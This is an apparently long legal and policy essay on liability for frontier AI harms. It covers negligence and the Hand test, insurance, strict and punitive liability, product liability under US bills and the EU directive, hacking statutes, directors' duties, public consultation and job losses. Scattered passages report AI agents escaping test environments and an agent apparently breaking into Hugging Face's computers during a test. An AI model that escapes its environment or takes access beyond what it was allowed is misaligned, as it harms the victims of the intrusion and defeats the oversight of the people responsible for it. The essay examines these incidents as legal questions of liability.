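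To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached this duty by failing to take reasonable precautions, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told a congressional panel in October 2026 that courts would look at the company's conduct. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said, according to Keith (2026) in *Panel*.

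### Duty and breach

A developer that runs an agent on its own computers creates whatever risk the agent poses, so a duty of care is unlikely to be the hardest element to prove if the agent escapes. Duty is harder to establish when a criminal misuses a released model. Courts hesitate to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime, and Arnold (2023) warned US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse. But courts make exceptions when a defendant could foresee the crime and made it easier. A company that had rated its own model as highly dangerous in a hacker's hands would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

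Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that developers remain responsible for known kinds of failure even when they cannot predict each output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*. An agent's escape from a test environment has been a known kind of failure since the summer of 2026. On his view, a company would therefore remain responsible for such an escape even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the model did.

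Courts consider what competitors do when deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions, but following common practice is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held their owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Similarly, if every developer's tests were designed for weaker models, a company that runs only those tests on a much stronger model may still be careless.

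In California, violating a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. A victim could use this rule against a developer that skipped a test promised in its SB 53 framework. The developer would answer that SB 53 is a transparency law, and a court could side with either party. Following the framework would not prove that the developer was careful, since the developer wrote it.

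### Causation and damage

Suppose a group of terrorists has a 6% chance of making a working pathogen without AI and a 10% chance with a certain model. The group uses the model, succeeds and kills people. Six of every ten such successes would have happened anyway, so there is a 40% chance that this one happened because of the model. The victims' families normally have to show that the model more likely than not caused the deaths. On these figures alone they would lose, even though the model raised the group's chance of success by two-thirds.

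A model that raised the chance to 15% would account for 60% of the successes, so a capability jump can make causation easier to prove. Records of the group's conversations with the model might show the model's contribution more directly, but the developer may have the only copy. The families must also connect the harm to the company's carelessness. If the company skipped a test, they must show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and led the company to prevent the attack.

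Negligence law does not compensate every loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to move out in 2015, local businesses sued for lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI agent disabled a large payment network, many shops that lost a week's sales could face the same obstacle. Nobody can sue in negligence over a near miss, because the claim requires actual harm.

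### The Hand test

Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A company owes a precaution if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, P is the size of that reduction.

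Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a $20 million test would halve that chance. The test prevents an expected loss of

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $1 trillion = $50 million

The test costs less than this, so the company has a duty to run it. Judges and juries seldom do the arithmetic explicitly, and nobody can measure such probabilities precisely. But a fairly large error wouldn't change the conclusion, because the test would be worth its cost even if the original chance of disaster were as low as 1 in 25,000.

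### Why damages deter too little

If the same developer has $50 billion in assets, it can lose only $50 billion, however much harm it does. Halving the risk therefore reduces the company's expected loss by only $2.5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million on the test. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of disaster.

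| Chance of disaster without the test | Expected loss the test prevents | Expected saving for the company | Does the company owe the $20 million test? | Does the test pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $250,000 | No | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $2.5 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $25 million | Yes | Yes |

At odds of 1 in 10,000, the company would need $400 billion in assets for the threat of damages alone to justify the test. This assumes that the victims always win. If they won half the time, the test would save the company just $1.25 million.

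Executives may run the test anyway, because they care about other people, fear ruin or want to protect the company's reputation. Damages also work much better for smaller accidents than for the disasters that capability jumps make more likely. If the worst possible loss were $10 billion, the company could pay all of it and would have a financial reason to take every precaution that the Hand test requires.

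### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance. The October panel discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Operators of large American nuclear plants buy private insurance and share larger losses through an industry pool. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect a developer's precautions and to charge more after a bad test result.

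If the developer in the example had to buy $200 billion of cover, the test would save the company and its insurer a combined $12.5 million, which is still less than the test costs. Few insurers would sell that much cover for a risk with no claims history, and those that did would have to guess the price. A pool would give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety, although a start-up might be unable to pay its share. Price-Anderson also caps the nuclear industry's liability. AI developers would probably ask for a similar cap, which would leave victims or taxpayers to bear the largest losses.

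Another option is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, would extend strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to identify a precaution the company neglected. The company would also have to consider the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions, and so whether to release the model at all.

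Developers can object to strict liability on the grounds that AI, unlike explosives, is now in common use, though only a few companies train frontier models. They can also argue that they would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. A company that helps to cure a disease earns much less than the cure is worth to patients, so strict liability could make it hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Strict liability also does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because the company still cannot pay more than it has.

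In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took.

In the example, the company could never pay $950 billion of the $1 trillion loss. At odds of 1 in 10,000, the expected value of this unpayable part is $95 million. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that injures a few people. If a court would charge the company $9.5 billion for the near miss, which it could pay, the expected cost to the company is also $95 million. A test that halves both chances then saves the company about $50 million, the same as the expected loss to society that the test prevents.

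Courts would be unlikely to award such a sum under present law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the injured people had lost $10 million, this award would be 950 times that. Many states also require malice or something close to it, a requirement Weil would drop. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. A company facing a $9.5 billion bill would have a strong reason to hide its near misses, and some disasters might happen without a near miss first.

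Weil's proposal corrects the company's incentive better than the other two, but it would be the hardest to put into practice. The shortcomings of all three are a good reason to require specific tests by statute, because a company would then have to run them even when doing so is unprofitable.

### When a model counts as a product

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts developed this law for physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claim concerned its design and not the ideas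 it expressed. Other courts are free to disagree with this early trial court ruling.

The AI LEAD Act, a pending Senate bill from September 2025, would define AI systems as products nationwide. It would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). To establish a design defect, they would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. That could be difficult after a capability jump, because the safest alternative may have been to wait a few months, and a court might not accept a delay as an alternative design.

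Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) objects that the bill would weaken America's lead in AI by making companies spend time and money on precautions. This is a fair objection to precautions that cost more than they save, but the Hand test does not require those.

The Future of Life Institute has also written a model state bill on product liability, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). It includes a legislative finding that courts have applied the existing rules inconsistently to software. According to the institute's summary, a developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered it substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

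### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must pass laws implementing it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A model already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive, at least until its developer substantially modifies it.

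A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity and its ability to acquire new features after release. A developer could therefore make a released model defective by giving it better tools that make it far more dangerous.

Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

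Under the state-of-the-art defence, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The defence depends on the best knowledge available anywhere, so a developer that skipped a well-known hacking test could not claim ignorance of what the test would have shown. A developer would have a better case if no existing test could have detected its model's dangerous ability.

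The defence also depends on what people learn while the product is under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it may control the model for as long as it is on sale. If researchers publish a better test six months after release, the developer would be wise to run it. Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, with exceptions for things used professionally. The directive sets no overall cap. A company whose systems an AI agent has broken into cannot claim under it, nor can someone who suffers only financial loss or discrimination.

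The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A European business attacked by an AI agent therefore still has to rely on national law, which varies among the 27 member states.

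### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* lists possible plaintiffs after a break-in like those of summer 2026, including the breached company, its workers, customers whose data the agent exposed, and shareholders. They could sue the developer, the company that deployed the agent, or even the breached company. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI.

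A new California law, AB 316, bars defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI itself. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame. Some developers try to shift liability to their customers by contract. One large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a clause may settle whether the provider or its customer pays, but it cannot take away the rights of a third party who never signed it.

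Pearson (2026) would instead shield end users of AI from negligence claims, on the grounds that the technology is too complex and unpredictable for them. That would suit an ordinary person who asks a chatbot for help, but it would be a poor rule for a business that gives an AI agent its passwords and stops monitoring it, because the business would have less reason to be careful.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), lets some victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it was written for people who mean to break in. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a provision about recklessly causing damage could reach a company that disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. However, that provision covers reckless damage only when the access itself was intentional. OpenAI intended to run a test, and nothing suggests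 that its staff intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states issued the first appellate ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on Amazon for its users, and the appeals court cancelled it. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the judges reasoned that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They reached the same conclusion under California's computer-access law.

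The technical design was very important to the outcome. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's browser and never communicated directly with Amazon's, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website, Who Is Really Doing the*. The court limited its decision to those facts. The Hugging Face attack involved no outside user, so if the agents were only tools, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for their user. That would help a plaintiff show who gained access, but not that the access was intentional.

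A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case. The computer-access law gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data, so the group may have trouble showing that it qualifies.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, is one of two federal proposals that would deal with agents directly. It would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.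 Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop them.

This change would matter because a plaintiff would have to prove that the developer knew what the agent could do, rather than that it intended a break-in. A capability jump would therefore directly affect the developer's duty. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, for example, would be strong evidence that it knew about Astra's hacking ability. Refusing to test would not reliably protect a company, since it might still have had "reason to know". The bill's weak point is the word "reasonable", because after a jump even experts may disagree about which safeguards are good enough. The panellists in Washington warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind just because its agent broke the law.

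Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Crowell & Moring says both proposals would create claims against developers and operators over hacking. Businesses such as Hugging Face, which have no claim under the EU's directive, could benefit most. Neither proposal is law, nor is the duty of care in the Senate draft.

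### What directors must do, and for whom

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Their directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Members of the public whom a model endangers cannot sue the directors for breaching these duties. Courts normally defer to a business decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts of interest.

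Directors must also oversee the company. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety problems to the board, and must not knowingly ignore warnings. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's case go forward.

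Dangerous capabilities are at least as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The developer's board should therefore receive test results and incident reports regularly, and should hear about a capability jump at once. Stockholders would have a serious claim if they could prove that a board knew of as many losses of control as California alleges at OpenAI and deliberately did nothing. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that senior officers have oversight duties too.

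Directors also may not break the law for profit. A board that knowingly violated SB 53 because it considered a $1 million penalty cheap would breach its duty of loyalty, even if the company made money.

Oversight claims against directors are hard to win because stockholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. They are most likely to succeed when the company has broken a law. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for taking ordinary business risks, so a board that lawfully releases a dangerous model after a proper discussion would probably not be liable. Any damages usually go to the company, not to the people injured by its model.

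Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore delay a profitable model for the public's sake without arguing that stockholders will eventually gain. The law does not require them to delay, and courts will accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike.

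Only stockholders can sue over that balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $500 billion, that means $10 billion in stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million in stock is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list their shares, which could make it much easier for investors to challenge a board that neglects safety, though many investors will care more about profits.

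OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in October 2025 as a condition of its restructuring. It agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also halt a release. Injured members of the public cannot enforce this agreement, so they depend on the attorneys general to act.

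## Public consultation and effects on society

OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide safety questions, but they do not have to consult anyone outside the company. None of the AI laws in force in California, the EU, South Korea or China requires a developer to consult the people a model may affect before training or releasing it, even if the model is far more capable than any before it.

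Part of the reason is that, as Dunne points out, the EU's AI Act and a US House discussion draft from June 2026 both follow the template of product-safety law. Such laws make a manufacturer check its product and report accidents, but they don't make it ask the public whether it should sell the product at all.

California's SB 53 requires developers to give people a way to contact them but does not require a reply. Cities cannot add that requirement, because the California Legislature overrode local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore could not order a public hearing on how they manage that risk.

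### Where the nearest rules fall short

The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from certain users of AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page lists them as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how people can complain, and then send the results to a regulator. A city that used AI to allocate housing benefits would have to do this, but the company that trained the underlying model would not. The city would not have to consult the tenants, since the Act's preamble says only that users "could" involve the groups affected. The duty does not apply yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

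Data protection law comes closer to requiring consultation, because it can bind the developer itself. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must carry out an assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It must also seek the views of those people "where appropriate". Training data usually includes personal data, so a developer may well have to carry out this assessment. But the company decides whether seeking views is appropriate, and it can cite commercial secrecy as a reason not to. The assessment also concerns the use of personal data, so it would hardly cover a model's new skill at hacking.

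The public has had more influence on European regulators than on developers. The AI Act's advisory forum, with members from industry, civil society and universities, advises the European Commission. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code of Practice, although the model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Both arrangements shape the general rules but give no one a say about a particular model.

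European employers must consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, though member states may exempt small firms. The duty covers only an employer's own staff. A bank that plans to replace 500 clerks with AI agents must therefore consult the clerks' representatives, but the developer of the agents does not have to, and the model is already on the market when the bank consults them.

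UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, published in 2023 to help governments apply its Recommendation, asks a project team to identify and involve the people affected. The assessment is voluntary, and UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies that buy AI systems.

### How environmental review gives the public a say

Environmental law shows what a real duty to consult could look like. Under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, a county that must decide whether to approve a large data centre goes through roughly these steps:

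1. **Trigger.** If there is substantial evidence that the project may significantly harm the environment, the county must prepare a full report before it decides.
2. **Draft.** The county publishes a draft that describes the likely harm, ways to reduce it, and alternatives, including not building.
3. **Comment.** Anyone can send comments, usually for 45 days.
4. **Response.** The county must answer every significant environmental point in writing and give reasons.
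5. **Decision.** The county must require feasible measures to reduce the harm. If serious harm would remain, it can approve the project only by explaining in writing why the benefits outweigh it.
6. **Court review.** Opponents generally have 30 days to sue. A judge checks whether the county followed the procedure and had evidence for its conclusions, and can cancel the approval.

The neighbours of a data centre can therefore demand an answer about its noise, water use and air pollution, but they have no similar right to an answer about the model a company trains inside it.

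### What would carry over to AI

The duty to respond would be the easiest step to copy. A company that raised a danger threshold in its safety framework, for example, would have to publish its reasons, as SB 53 already requires, and also respond on the record to researchers who had evidence against the change. It could still raise the threshold.

A government decision triggers environmental review, but frontier models don't need government approval, so a legislature would have to choose another trigger for public consultation. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and that review would be a natural time to consult people about thresholds and safeguards.

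Consultation about a particular model can take too long. A 45-day comment period would have lasted longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the start of the rollout, and the company would then have needed time to respond to the comments. Environmental law has a partial solution. Once a county has finished an environmental report, it normally needs a new one only if the project changes or important new information shows that the harm will be worse. A developer could likewise consult on its general plans every year and, after a capability jump, hold a short extra round limited to what had changed.

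Secrecy limits what the public can usefully discuss. California keeps the locations of archaeological sites out of public environmental reports so that looters can't find them, and a developer could similarly leave out the details of a dangerous biology test. The public could then say little about whether the test was sound, so experts with access to the secret results should judge that. But people could still say how much risk they would accept for faster medical research, or whether hospitals should get a powerful security tool before banks do, and they are better placed than the experts to judge these trade-offs.

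The affected public is also far larger. If one person in 100,000 worldwide commented on a new model, the developer would receive about 80,000 comments. It would probably summarise them with its own AI, which critics would have good reason to distrust. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country planning a project that could harm its neighbours' environment to notify them and let their public comment. This works for a power station near a border, but it would be unmanageable if every country counted as a neighbour. Asking a representative sample seems more practical than inviting everyone to write in.

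Courts could review AI companies' consultations as they do those for building projects, but with narrower powers. A judge can tell whether a company answered its critics without deciding whether the model is safe. But opponents of building projects sometimes sue mainly to cause delay, and AI companies could do the same to their rivals. A court could therefore be allowed to order a company to answer its critics properly, but not to stop a release merely because the consultation was poor.

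### What the developers have tried

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people. The results did not bind the company. The programme covered only how models should behave, for example whether a chatbot should give medical advice. It left out economic effects and the sharing of benefits, though OpenAI acknowledged that these also suited a democratic process.

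Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants for gathering democratic input on AI, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The ten winning teams found that people's views often changed from one day to the next and that participants recruited online tended to be unusually optimistic about AI. One team in the Philippines struggled because speech-recognition software worked badly in local languages. Another team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. A clause on updating the rules as AI's capabilities grew received average support of 85% from that team's participants.

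In a June 2023 pilot, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit working with OpenAI, asked members of the US public to rank the risks of AI. According to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking was meant to inform both the testing of models and the criteria for releasing them.

Anthropic worked with the same nonprofit on an experiment that did change a model. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that its own staff chose. For the experiment, 1,002 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, suggested principles and voted on one another's suggestions, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The organisers screened out people who did not know what generative AI was.

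Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they stopped a majority from simply outvoting everyone else. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, with different patterns of opinion. The researchers then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

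A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the public constitution. One with 100% support in group A and 70% in group B scored 0.70 and failed, while one with 86% support in both groups scored 0.74 and passed. If the groups were the same size, total support would be almost equal, at 85% and 86%.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public constitution shared roughly half its concepts and values with the company's own and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a small research model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as disability and physical appearance, and did equally well on language and mathematics. Users found the two models equally helpful and harmless.

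This is decent evidence that public input need not make a model worse, although it comes from a single experiment with small models. Participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model or who should get it, and moderators removed, for instance, a suggestion to keep AI from people with criminal records. The researchers doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers, so an outside body would struggle to run such a process without the company's cooperation.

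### What followed the experiments

In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It published a new 79-page constitution in January 2026. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) criticizes the new document for not mentioning the experiment and Anthropic for deciding the contents alone. Abiri argues that openness about a company's values is different from democratic approval of them. This seems right, though a vote by 1,002 Americans would not have given the company a mandate from the rest of the world either.

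Both companies still ask for people's views. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their preferences matched the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, about 80% of the time. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes these rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this work.

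Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The study missed everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who might lose work because others do. Anthropic promises on its *Societal impacts* page to turn such research into changes to its models and products, but it has made no similar promise about decisions to train or release a model.

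In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate incident reports and pre-release testing. They modelled it on the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. That organisation answers to a federal agency, but Austin notes that the new body would not.

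Others want to give randomly chosen citizens some decision-making power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would study AI for three months and then choose three model constitutions. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. The federal testing body could reconvene the council if a rise in capabilities made a constitution inadequate, which makes the proposal well suited to a capability jump. Still, the council would decide only how models behave, and a company could avoid the requirement by giving up the contracts.

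*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast AI should advance. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, and a hunter leaves to chase a hare only when he stops trusting the others. If companies and countries are in the same position, they lack trust in each other, and evaluators hired by one company cannot reassure a rival government. The comparison fails if a country would rather win the race than share a safe slowdown. President Trump's statements suggest that he would rather win, and an assembly could not change that preference by making each side more trustworthy.

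The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI is asking the UN to include citizens' assemblies in future dialogues. For now the dialogue can inform governments but places no duty on developers.

### A million lost jobs

Besides catastrophic accidents, people worry about harms such as job losses, misinformation and damage to mental health, which keep appearing in polls (Rose, 2026, *Toward Representative AI Governance*). The American laws on frontier AI leave out most such harms because those harms are gradual, economic or political.

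In a hypothetical case, a new model can do most office work, and employers in California dismiss a million people over three years because of it. The table compares these job losses with California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the same losses in Europe with the EU's definition of systemic risk.

| Question | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the right kind of harm? | Probably not, since a lost wage is neither an injury nor clearly a loss of property | Yes, harm to "society as a whole" counts |
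| Is it large enough? | Only if the wages count as property | Yes, the effect on the EU market would be significant |
| Did it happen in the right way? | No, thousands of employers made separate decisions, so there was no single incident | Yes, it spread through many products built on the model |
| Did the model do the right kind of thing? | No, it did ordinary office work | Arguable, because the risk must be specific to the most advanced models |

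If a million workers who each earned $50,000 a year lost their jobs, they would lose $50 billion in yearly wages, fifty times the $1 billion property threshold in California's SB 53. The law covers intangible property, and American courts treat some tenured public jobs as property under the Constitution. But most private employers in the United States can dismiss workers at any time, so their workers have no property right in next year's wages.

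The job losses would probably cause more than 50 deaths. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had a yearly death rate 10 to 15% higher than expected, even 20 years later. If 4,000 of the million office workers would normally die each year, a 10% increase would mean 400 extra deaths a year. SB 53 would still not cover these deaths, because they would not come from a single incident.

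The EU's definition could cover the job losses, especially after a capability jump. It includes only risks specific to the most advanced models, so the argument for covering the losses is much stronger if employers could not have replaced the same workers with older models. If the losses are covered, the developer would have to assess and reduce the risk.

In practice, a developer might never assess unemployment as a risk. The Code of Practice requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company itself would have to identify unemployment as a further risk. It is also unclear how a developer would reduce that risk, since it can delay a model or limit its uses but cannot retrain workers on a large scale.

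### Power and public institutions

AI could also concentrate power in a few companies without anyone breaking the law. A developer whose model speeds up its research could pull ahead of its rivals, earn more, buy more chips and pull further ahead. Each step might look like ordinary business success. SB 53's definition would not cover the result, however much of the economy came to depend on that company.

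Governments can lose control of their own work in a similar way. A welfare agency might replace 2,000 caseworkers with an AI system and, five years later, have few people left who know how to decide a claim without it. If the supplier then doubles the price or changes how the system treats disabled applicants, the minister can object but may be unable to stop using it. This can happen without an attack on the agency or any incident to report.

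Something like this may already have happened in the US military. Citing press reports, Abiri writes that the armed forces kept using Claude to help identify targets during strikes on Iran in March 2026, after the government had banned it, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. He also argues that legislatures should decide whether AI may help choose bombing targets, so that the decision does not depend on one chief executive's principles. SB 53 would not help with either problem, because California's definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

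Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. This is a useful promise about a danger that American AI law mostly ignores. But the constitution covers only the company's general-purpose models, and Anthropic has said that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it.

Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) finds that AI threatens elections and public debate but could also improve government services and help citizens take part in decisions. A law that treated every political effect of AI as a danger would hinder those benefits.

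### Whether other laws are a better home

Many people would leave AI's effects on jobs and market power to labour, tax and competition law rather than catastrophic-risk law. A developer doesn't know which employers will dismiss staff and has little influence over them, while governments already run unemployment insurance and retraining schemes that help workers whatever caused the job loss. Tax law can share out the gains from AI, and competition authorities know far more about monopolies than an office that studies biological weapons does. If catastrophic-risk law also covered unemployment, a company might have to treat a model's usefulness as a hazard, because software that saves labour usually threatens somebody's job.

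The main reply is that these laws mostly take effect after the harm has occurred. Large American employers must normally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and unemployment benefits in most states last no more than 26 weeks. Neither helps much if a whole occupation disappears. Tax revenue would also fall just when more people needed support. American employers and workers together pay 15.3% of wages in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare, so losing a million jobs at $50,000 each would cost those programmes about $7.7 billion a year.

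Competition law can be slow as well. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not order remedies until September 2025. Merger control is an exception, since authorities can block a purchase before it happens, but it doesn't apply to a company that grows by building a better model.

Saffron Huang, who helped lead Anthropic's experiment, has argued for "pre-distribution", which means arranging who will benefit from AI before it causes disruption instead of compensating the losers later. *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, a panel discussion published by The UnPopulist, contrasts this with a universal basic income paid after jobs are lost. Legislatures could do much of this through tax and labour law if they acted early enough. To do so, they would need to know what was coming, and the developer usually learns first what a new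 model can do.

It is probably most sensible to leave the remedies to those older laws and require the developer to provide the warning. After a capability jump, a large developer could send labour and competition authorities a short assessment of the kinds of work its model can now do, how reliably it does them and at what cost. The assessment would not need to predict how many people will lose their jobs, which the company cannot know. It would give governments a few months to prepare retraining and benefits, and unions something concrete to raise when employers consult them.
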